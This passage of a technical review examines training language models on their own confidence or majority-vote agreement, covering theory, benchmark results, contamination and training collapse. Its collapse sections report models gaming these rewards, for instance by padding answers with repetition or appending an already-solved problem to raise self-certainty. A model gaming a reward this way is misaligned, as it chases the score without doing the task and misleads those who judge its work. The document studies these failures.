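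In most of its experiments, TTRL trained the model on the same benchmark questions later used to test it, but without their answers. Training made 10 passes over MATH-500 and 80 passes over the 30 AIME problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 before | After | MATH-500 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | 55.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
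| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 | 69.2 | 89.6 | 90.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 15 points on MATH-500 when trained with agreement as the reward, but less than two from entropy minimization. Agreement may be the better signal for that model, but the comparison is uneven because the agreement-based training used the test questions.

Training on the test questions doesn't explain the whole effect. Zuo and colleagues found improvements even when a model trained on one benchmark was tested on another. Agarwal and colleagues rewarded agreement among four responses to ordinary training prompts and got a mathematics average of 40.7%, close to the 42.1% that GRPO reached with known answers. Further evidence comes from the GRPO run in which Zhao and colleagues used the most common answer as the label.

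Later studies have been less favorable to TTRL. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the method with 64 responses for voting and 32 for the update. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 52.1% on MATH-500, compared with 61.6% in the original experiments. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual competition problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that its initial majority vote had gotten wrong, but it also began to fail on some that the vote had gotten right. The study attributes these failures to repeated rewards for a wrong majority answer.

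### What the methods need

| Method | What earns a high reward | Level | Needs answers that software can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | High self-certainty, averaged over tokens | Token | No |
| RENT | Low token entropy | Token | No |
| EM-RL-token | Low token entropy, summed | Token | No |
| EM-RL-sequence | High log-probability of the response | Whole response | No |
| RLSC | High probability of the response | Whole response | No |
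| TTRL | The most common final answer | Final answer | Yes |
| EMPO | A meaning that many samples share | Final answer | Yes |

The methods that don't compare answers can train on code and other open-ended output, where agreement is hard to define. They also compute a reward from each response separately, while TTRL needs many samples to find a reliable majority. But a token-level reward depends on everything the model writes, while a reward for agreement depends only on the final answer. The style and length of a response can therefore raise the token-level reward by raising confidence, without improving the answer.

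### Scale

These experiments are small compared with the training of leading models. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues went up to 14 billion, and Zuo and colleagues went up to 32 billion. The datasets ranged from a single prompt to 60,000, and nearly all of the data was mathematics or code. The two 2026 follow-ups to TTRL still report results on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

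*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists confidence and agreement among several ways to train a model without human judgment of each response. Others include running a program or checking the outcome of a game. The systems it describes from larger developers mostly get their rewards from sources other than the model's own confidence. DeepSeek-R1 used known answers and program tests, ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking compared responses with reference answers, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 used explicit criteria for success.

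## Why does training on confidence improve accuracy without any correct answers?

A confidence reward adds no information about the right answer beyond what the model's own outputs already contain. He et al. argue that training on it sharpens the model, meaning it moves probability toward the answers the model already prefers. Accuracy rises if those answers are mostly right.

### The sharpening theorem

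The proof covers TTRL's 0-or-1 reward for matching the majority answer. It starts from an objective that weighs reward against distance from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The exact solution reweights each response by its reward and divides by a constant $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

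This model maximizes the objective because the objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the KL term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

Under the majority reward, every response with the majority answer gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, and every other response gets a factor of 1. If the majority answer has total probability $p$ before the update and $p^*$ after it, then

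$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each ideal update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a majority answer that starts at 40%, three updates are enough to make it nearly certain:

| Ideal updates | Odds of the majority answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 64% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 83% |
| 3 | 13.4 | 93% |

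The calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

The multiplication repeats only if each update uses the latest model as its reference. If the reference stays frozen, as in Intuitor, and the majority answer doesn't change, the optimum remains at 64%. That limit has little practical effect at common settings, because with $\beta = 0.005$ a single factor is $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$.

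An invented set of ten problems shows how sharpening can raise accuracy. On six of them, the model's most common answer is right and has a probability of 40%. On the other four, the most common answer is wrong and the right one has a probability of 20%. A single sample is therefore right 32% of the time on average. If training sharpens the model until it always gives its most common answer, it is right 60% of the time, although it has learned no new answers. A single response is then as accurate as a majority vote over many samples was before training.

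### From ideal updates to real ones

In real training, one gradient step moves the model only part of the way to the optimum. He and colleagues write $\eta_k$ for the fraction of the distance that update $k$ covers:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k\,(p^*_{k+1} - p_k)$$

The theorem in the paper's main text assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. These assumptions are too weak to support the theorem's conclusion, because the probability could rise from 40% to 45%, then to 47.5%, and so on, without ever reaching 50%.

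The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that $\eta_k$ never falls below some positive number $\eta_{\min}$. With $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$ and a starting probability of $p_0$, this gives

$$1-p_{k+1} \le (1-p_k)\left(1 - \eta_{\min}\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_0}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_0}\right)$$

The distance to certainty shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update, so the majority answer's probability approaches 100%. (The published proof reverses an inequality at this step, and using $p_0$ fixes it.) The theorem's convergence rate, $e^{-1/\beta}$, holds only if every update reaches the optimum.

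The theorem also describes the final model as the starting model restricted to responses with the majority answer. This isn't guaranteed for real updates. An ideal update preserves the relative probabilities of those responses, but a gradient step can favor some of them, such as the shorter ones.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four problems, drawing 1,024 responses per update. Each problem kept the same majority answer, whose probability started between 7% and 15% and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 updates. Their ordinary runs draw only eight responses per problem. If the most common answer has a probability of 12.7%, as on one of the four problems, eight samples miss it entirely about a third of the time. Those runs also train the same weights on thousands of problems, so an update on one problem can change the majority answer on another problem. They use no KL penalty by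 default, so $\beta$ has no corresponding setting. The theorem therefore describes training on one problem with a stable majority answer well, but it doesn't prove what happens in a full run.

For other rewards, the paper only sketches a proof, which assumes that more probable responses get higher rewards. Self-certainty doesn't meet this condition, so the result doesn't cover Intuitor. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that raising self-certainty lowers entropy in a simplified model with a separate parameter for each output. But the proof covers training that follows the gradient of self-certainty itself, while Intuitor uses self-certainty only to weight sampled responses.

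### Knowledge that is hard to reach

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) offers a more general theory. Training a model on its own outputs can make information the model already has easier to use, though it cannot create new information. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can take an enormous search. A model may therefore be able to recognize a good response that it rarely writes. Training does the search in advance and stores the result in the weights, so users no longer need to draw many samples for every question.

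In the simplest version, the reward is the log-probability of the response under the starting model. The solution to the KL-regularized objective is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares the probabilities and rescales them, so three responses at 60%, 20% and 20% move to 82%, 9% and 9%.

The theory covers two training methods. The first draws $N$ responses per prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one. It works if the starting model has enough "coverage", meaning that good responses are likely enough to appear among the samples. A response with a probability of 1% appears among 50 samples 39% of the time, but one with a probability of one in a million almost never does. The second method, reinforcement learning, can in principle succeed with less coverage if it deliberately explores unusual responses.

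Huang and colleagues tested selecting responses by sequence probability on seven models and six tasks. The most probable of 50 samples was often more accurate than the response from greedy decoding, and fine-tuning on such samples preserved some of the gain. The theory explains how a model can learn to produce its highest-scoring responses, but it assumes those responses are good. This assumption can fail, as it did for the translation systems that gave the highest probability to an empty output.

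### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems to observe sharpening directly. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight samples per update and average log-probability as the reward.

The answer from greedy decoding changed between right and wrong on only three of the 25 problems. On two, it went from wrong to right, and the highest-scoring sample was usually right during training. On the third, it went from right to wrong, while the highest-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model just became more confident in the answer it already gave.

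A net gain of one problem in 25 is small, but accuracy under greedy decoding doesn't reflect the whole benefit. A model can solve a problem with greedy decoding and still get it wrong in many random samples. Sharpening removes those errors, as in the ten-problem example.

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. They then tested the model on two problems it had not trained on, and its answers to both went from wrong to right. Its answers to the same two problems had also become right when it trained on them directly, so these problems were probably unusually easy to change. The result is therefore weak evidence that such training helps on problems in general.

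A larger experiment used 32 problems whose majority answer was wrong. He and colleagues drew 64 responses to each problem in a training set of about 17,000 and selected the 32 from problems where more than 40% agreed on a wrong answer. During training with the majority reward, at most one or two of the 32 majority answers were right at any early step, and none were right after 100 steps. Accuracy still improved on competition problems from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

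Sharpening explains why the model settled on wrong answers to the 32 training problems, but not why its accuracy rose on other problems. Learning those answers can't have helped, so the model probably learned something more general about how to write a solution.

### Learning the answer format

One such general lesson is to put the final answer where the grading software looks for it. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a confidence reward and sorted its MATH-500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether the format was correct:

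| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

(The paper gives 235 right answers after 40 updates, but its separate counts add up to 261, so it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong.)

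After 20 updates, the number of answers that were both right and correctly formatted had risen by 28, which would look like a gain of almost six points on the benchmark. But the total number of right answers, regardless of format, had fallen by two, so the whole apparent gain in this run came from format.

If this explanation is right, instruction-tuned models should gain less, because they already follow format instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that they did. They also blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Training substantially improved blends with up to 15% tuned weights but hardly improved a blend with 20%. Blends with more tuned weights also generally started with lower entropy, so the experiment can't show whether they gained less because they already followed the format or because they had little uncertainty left to remove.

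Poor evaluation of the starting model can exaggerate gains in the same way. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about confidence rewards. In most, the starting model's reported score was well below its official score or its score in a standardized evaluation. In several, even the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when it is evaluated properly. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better prompts, recommended sampling temperatures, longer output limits and better answer extraction could produce much of the gain without training.

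Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500 ranges from 43.8% to 51.4% across the confidence-reward studies. The model and the benchmark are the same, so the difference must come from the evaluation.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If a reward with no information about correctness produces much the same gain as a confidence reward, the information in the confidence reward can't be the main cause. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

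| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The known answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers came from problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong, much as in the 32-problem experiment. Rewarding agreement raised accuracy by 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than rewarding answers by coin toss. Most of the gain could therefore have come from the training process itself rather than from information in the votes.

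By contrast, OLMo2-7B gained only when the reward used known answers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only from informative rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models, and it worked consistently on the Qwen models but often failed on the others. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did improve in the original TTRL experiments.

Part of the gain in Qwen comes from what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its solution without being able to run the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% or more.

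A rough calculation from these numbers shows that the increase in code reasoning explains only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, raising the share of code reasoning from 65% to 90% would have increased overall accuracy by about 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even a share of 100% would have added only 11.5 points, while random rewards added 21.

The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, so it is also unclear why they would push a model in any particular direction. *Spurious Rewards*, in its 2026 version, attributes the direction to clipping in GRPO, which favors behavior that is already likely. For example, with a clipping range of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.85 to 1 without reaching the upper limit, but if it falls to 0.68, clipping removes the incentive to lower it further. As a result, random rewards tend to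 make likely tokens more likely.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It argues that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. It also notes that prompt format can substantially change the starting scores of Qwen-Math models.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that accuracy can't be the whole explanation either. They compared a version of OLMo-2-7B from the end of its main pretraining with a slightly later one that had also trained on more curated and task-focused data. Both versions then trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of responses. On the earlier version's responses, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On the later version's responses, they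 gained 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models.

The gains also depended on the instruction in the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, training with random rewards raised accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never went above 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, so training must have strengthened a general way of responding to math instructions.

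The highest scores in this study call for caution, because picking the best of many random runs by test accuracy requires the correct answers. The later OLMo version reached 80% in its best run on the earlier model's responses, but the average gain in that setting was only 4.5 points.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

Some of the gain may come from memory, because language models train on web text that can include benchmark questions and their solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model given only part of a MATH-500 question could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

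*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) generated new arithmetic problems to rule out memorized answers. On these problems, accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5 beyond what the starting model could do, while random or wrong rewards did not.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on wrong rewards. On MATH-500, the answers were easier for the model to predict after training, but the full text was harder. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaked questions, the answers were no easier to predict. They traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling particular neurons. But they counted questions as "leaked" if the model's answers went from wrong to right during training, which partly assumes the conclusion.

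The same concern applies to the sharpening experiments, where some of the answers that became more likely may have been memorized. Yan et al. also found signs of memorized questions in Qwen3-8B. He et al. used a smaller model from the same family, took their single problems from MATH-500, and measured improvement on competitions from 2023 and 2024.

Memorization can't explain all of the gains. Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems, which the models can't have seen before. Yan and colleagues also saw a small improvement on LiveMathBench, and it came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this improvement to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

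Some of the best evidence that confidence rewards can do more than recover memorized answers comes from OLMo. Intuitor raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's score on MATH500 by seven points, nearly as much as GRPO did with known answers. Shao and colleagues got little or no gain from random and wrong rewards on the same model, and Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorization in the OLMo version they tested. Better formatting could still account for some of Intuitor's gain.

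### New ability or easier access

The usual way to distinguish a new ability from easier access to an existing one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If each sample is right with probability $q$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises that 2% to 60%, users will see a large improvement, but pass@256 will hardly change.

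Sharpening should lower pass@k for large $k$. In the ten-problem example, the starting model would solve practically all ten problems within 256 attempts. After full sharpening, it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 32% to 60%, while pass@256 drops from almost 100% to 60%.

Even training with known answers may not give a model new abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which it raised pass@1 in mathematics and code but did not improve pass@k for large $k$. Confidence rewards provide less information than known answers, so there is even less reason to expect new abilities from them.

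Pass@k is an imperfect test of whether training adds new abilities because it counts lucky guesses as successes. On multiple-choice questions, it approaches 100% for any model that guesses often enough. Also, a response that appears once in a million samples has no practical use, so making it common could reasonably count as a new ability.

One result from He and colleagues seems to go beyond sharpening. If TTRL only made the starting model's majority answers more likely, its accuracy could not exceed that model's majority-vote accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 samples before TTRL, and 68.1% with single responses afterward. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. Their appendix lists the benchmark as AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues reported only 40.2% on it for the 7-billion-parameter model after TTRL, so the benchmark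 may be mislabeled.

He and colleagues conclude that the trained model can solve a broader range of problems. The comparison shows that training changed some majority answers from wrong to right, which the theorem's assumption of a stable majority rules out. But the starting model may already have given those right answers in a minority of its 1,024 samples. The trained model would show a new ability only if it solved problems that the starting model got wrong in all 1,024 samples.

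## What happens when confidence is optimized for longer?

Most of the gains from confidence rewards come from short runs. Intuitor's main experiment has 58 updates, RLSC trains for 10 or 20 steps, and Agarwal and colleagues stopped their runs early. When researchers keep training, accuracy usually peaks and then falls while the reward stays high or keeps rising, a pattern they call collapse.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

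He et al. ran the broadest test of longer training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They compared five rewards: the majority vote from TTRL, self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and sequence probability.

With the majority reward, accuracy on competition problems at first matched or exceeded that of a run with known answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. "Reward accuracy", the share of sampled answers that get the same reward from the majority vote as they would from an answer key, also fell.

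For each reward, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per problem, the KL penalty and the mini-batch size, which determines how often the weights change before the model samples new answers. Nearly every setting ended in decline. Self-certainty was the main exception, staying stable in most settings but gaining little. A longer run that combined all the stabilizing choices, apparently with the majority reward, still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

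Sharpening alone can explain only a small drop in accuracy. In the earlier ten-problem example, accuracy would reach 68% if the model first sharpened on the six problems where its majority answer is right, then fall to 60% as it sharpened on the other four. Accuracy can't drop below that of a majority vote unless the majority answers change.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer can change that answer, because a model that answered "1" to every question would earn the full reward. Fixed rewards can also do severe damage. When He and colleagues reused the same majority rewards for 1,024 small updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1 and accuracy on all three test competitions fell to zero.

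Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, construct a small example of the same rise and fall for self-certainty. A model writes two tokens, and the first decides whether the answer is right. It has three options: B (wrong, initially 80% likely), C (right, 19%) and W (wrong, 1%). The reward is lowest after B, higher after C and highest after W. Training changes the probabilities to

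$$p_\theta(b) = \frac{p_0(b)\,e^{d_b\theta}}{\sum_{b'} p_0(b')\,e^{d_{b'}\theta}}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability, $d_b$ is 0 for B, 1 for C and 2 for W, and $\theta$ grows from zero as training continues.

| θ | B (wrong) | C (right) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

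Accuracy rises at first because the right answer scores higher than the most common wrong one, then falls because a rare wrong answer scores higher still. Average self-certainty keeps increasing while accuracy falls. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness when $N$ is large. The example proves that self-certainty training can behave this way, but doesn't show how often it does in real models.

### How each formula fails

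Sequence probability falls with every added token, so using it as a reward favors short answers even when the model is equally sure of each token. In experiments by He and colleagues, this reward led to overly brief answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the logarithm of sequence probability as the reward, answer length and accuracy dropped rapidly.

Dividing by length removes this incentive but creates the opposite one, because a model can raise its average confidence by adding text that is easy to predict. If a 300-token solution has an average token entropy of 0.4 nats, adding 700 tokens of repetition at 0.01 nats lowers the average entropy to 0.13 nats. In experiments by He and colleagues, optimizing either token entropy or average log-probability led to repetitive answers.

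Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already produced a lot of repetitive text. After a few updates with an entropy reward, it wrote the same character whatever the prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy with the entropy reward as with Intuitor. Over two passes through the data, however, the entropy-trained model's accuracy fell steadily and its answers grew longer, while the Intuitor model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

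The majority reward depends only on the final answer, so shortening or padding the text doesn't directly raise the reward. It also stops affecting training on a problem once all the answers agree, because GRPO then gives every answer an advantage of zero.

It is less clear why self-certainty decays slowly. He et al. suggest that moving away from a uniform distribution is a less aggressive goal than maximizing probability. In the four-token example, self-certainty can rise without the model committing to one of the leading candidates, which suggests a more specific reason. But self-certainty is an average over tokens, so predictable padding should be able to raise it too.

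### Shrinking answers in code

Jin and colleagues studied longer training on 6,753 programming problems. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. They sampled 16 answers per problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and used no KL penalty. They tested four confidence rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the top two token probabilities. For comparison, they ran GRPO with test cases.

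| Measure | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | GRPO with tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Trajectory entropy (lower is more confident) | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning tokens | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

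The confidence rewards worked at first. On LiveCodeBench, the token-entropy run peaked at 16.6% accuracy at step 30, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100. The self-certainty run peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200, when its answers had fewer than 650 tokens.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on how answer length changed. According to the main text, all four rewards shortened answers by step 100. In the appendix, with the default 16 samples, only self-certainty ended with short answers. The other three rewards produced answers of about 8,000 tokens, near the limit, with almost no entropy. With 8 or 12 samples, those three ended with short answers. The appendix follows the 16-sample runs to about step 150 or later, so the answers may have shrunk first and then grown longer through repetition, but Jin and colleagues don't describe such a reversal.

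Some of the damage can persist after the reward changes. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them for 40 more steps with GRPO using test cases. Models from step 50 of self-certainty training reached 15.1% accuracy, about the same as GRPO from scratch, but those from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. Models first trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% even from step 105.

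For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the confidence rewards were not clearly better than random rewards, which carry no information. With a 16,000-token limit, the model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench with random rewards and 14.5% with the best confidence reward. Random rewards also did about as well as the confidence rewards on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

Qwen3-4B was an exception. Training with self-certainty as the reward raised its LiveCodeBench accuracy to 41.5%, compared with 34.6% for GRPO with test cases, and the lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. This is good evidence that collapse does not always happen early, but the run was too short to show whether it would happen later.

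### Why Intuitor's answers grew longer

Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding self-certainty made Qwen2.5-3B's answers longer, whereas Jin and colleagues found that it made answers much shorter. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting models, though neither study tested this.

A self-certainty reward doesn't consistently favor longer or shorter answers. GRPO compares a model's answers to the same problem, so training shifts length toward that of the answers with higher self-certainty. Qwen2.5-3B is a base model that often answered briefly. If it explains a solution step by step, each step makes the next easier to predict, which can raise average self-certainty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B began at about 7,300 tokens per answer, and such long reasoning traces typically contain many false starts and changes of approach. Self-certainty is often low at those points, so removing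 them can also raise the average.

A result from Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, which began with long stretches of nonsense, Intuitor shortened the answers.

The training settings also differed. Intuitor used a KL penalty and a limit of 3,072 tokens, and its main run was short. The code study used no KL penalty in its main runs and trained for longer, so its model could drift further. Training both models with the same settings could separate these causes.

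### Does updating the scorer prevent collapse?

Zhao and colleagues argue that self-certainty is hard to exploit if the scoring model is updated along with the model being trained. They compared two runs with 224 answers per update. A frozen copy of the starting model scored the answers in one run, while in the other the current model scored its own answers, as in standard Intuitor.

Around update 100, the model with the frozen scorer learned to add a second, already solved problem after its answer. The extra text raised its average self-certainty without improving the solution to the original problem. Answer length jumped and accuracy collapsed. The run with the updated scorer remained stable.

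It isn't obvious why updating the scorer should prevent this. Rewarding a certain kind of padding makes the current model more likely to write it, and so probably more confident in it. Zhao and colleagues also saw similar behavior with an updated scorer. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes solved the given problem and then started an unrelated one. Intuitor made this more common until the researchers changed its settings. In another run with the 7B model, a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ led to a short improvement and then a decline, while $1 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable.

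How training uses the score matters too. Zhao and colleagues also used negative self-certainty directly as the loss, so that each update changed the weights to raise the score itself, rather than only weighting sampled answers by it. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Direct optimization makes the score easier to raise because the model can lower the probabilities of irrelevant tokens at every position without finding a better solution.

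Weighting the sampled answers doesn't remove the danger. GRPO's normalization limits how large any answer's advantage can be, but Lu and colleagues prove that accuracy in their three-option example still falls to zero.

They also reran Intuitor on MATH, with eight answers per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.005. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 73.43% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero as its self-certainty rose. An updated scorer and a KL penalty therefore don't reliably prevent collapse.

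The severity of the collapse varied a lot, even within the same paper. In another comparison by Lu and colleagues, Intuitor fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%. Part of the drop to zero may come from answers that ran past the 3,072-token limit. When Lu and colleagues raised the limit for one example, the collapsed model wrote 3,641 tokens.

The task in that example was to add up the proper divisors of 284, and then add up the proper divisors of the result. The model calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 out of its list of divisors. It checked the incomplete list repeatedly and gave a wrong final answer. The average self-certainty of this response was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for a correct response from an earlier checkpoint.

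Two further tests by Lu and colleagues suggest that the ranking of answers, rather than the size of the scores, causes the loss of accuracy. In one, the two most self-certain answers in each group of eight received a reward of 1 and the others received 0. Accuracy reached 75.89% at step 20 but ended at 6.14%. In the other, they excluded a random 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers from training, and accuracy ended at 0%, 3.12% and 15.14% respectively. They ran each setting only once. Their own method, which compares several levels of certainty within each answer instead of one average, lost much less accuracy.

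Other groups have reported similar failures. According to Lu and colleagues, 2026 studies by Ghimire and colleagues and by Joarder and colleagues found that models trained with internal rewards improve at first and then decline, and another, by Jang and colleagues, gives evidence that self-certainty training can make entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 self-training study by Shafayat and colleagues, which found that models can exploit majority rewards when the majority answer is wrong.

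The evidence favors a narrower version of the claim by Zhao and colleagues. An updated scorer was safer than a frozen one in their comparison. With suitable settings, Intuitor can stay stable for one or two passes through a small dataset, but it can still collapse with longer training, a different model or a higher learning rate.

### What delays collapse

The abstract of the paper by He and colleagues attributes the timing of collapse to the model "rather than engineering choices". But their own experiments show that training settings matter a great deal. All of these runs used the majority reward on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

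| Setting | When collapse occurred |
|---|---|
| Mini-batch of 1 | Within 20 steps |
| 32 answers per problem | Within 180 steps |
| 16 answers per problem | Within 220 steps |
| 8 answers per problem, mini-batch of 64 | Not within one pass, about 270 steps |
| All stabilizing choices combined | About 1,000 steps |

The effect of mini-batch size looks smaller when collapse is timed in weight updates instead of steps. Each step covers 64 problems, so a mini-batch of 1 updates the weights 64 times per step, or 1,280 times in 20 steps, while a mini-batch of 64 updates them once per step. The fastest and slowest collapses in the table both took roughly 1,000 updates. The number of answers per problem had a separate effect, since it changed when collapse happened without changing the number of updates per step.

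Jin and colleagues also found that extra updates sped up collapse under the token-entropy reward. With three rounds of updates on each batch of answers, accuracy ended at 8.3% instead of 13.9%. GRPO with test cases benefited from the extra rounds (and a looser clipping limit), reaching 17.7%. More optimization makes errors in the reward matter more, but it is not harmful in itself.

A KL penalty helped only modestly. In experiments by He and colleagues, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the decline under the majority reward by about 40 steps. In the code study, a KL penalty slowed the loss of entropy but did not prevent collapse.

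Results differ on whether a higher temperature helps. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 delayed collapse for three of the five rewards that He and colleagues tested. In the code study, all four confidence rewards ended with lower accuracy at 1.2 than at 0.8, although Jin and colleagues recommend high temperatures.

Training on very few problems had a much larger effect. He and colleagues drew subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems and trained on each for 600 updates with the majority reward. The runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

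They also trained on just the 40 problems of AMC 2023, without the answers. Accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 improved and then leveled off. When they trained on the full set of 17,000 problems, accuracy rose and then fell, as before.

He et al. suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally, leaving its general abilities intact. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, and it was about twice that with 512 problems. GRPO may explain part of the effect more simply. With 32 problems, the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time, so all the advantages become zero and training nearly stops. With thousands of problems, the model's answers to some of them nearly always still disagree.

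If that is the main reason, small datasets should offer less protection with token-level rewards, because two answers almost never have exactly the same confidence. The code study is consistent with this. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, decline came later than in their main experiment. But answers still shortened sharply around step 70, and self-certainty training lowered accuracy on those problems from 16% to 10%. This evidence is inconclusive because 279 problems is between the stable and unstable dataset sizes in the majority-reward experiment.

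### The starting model

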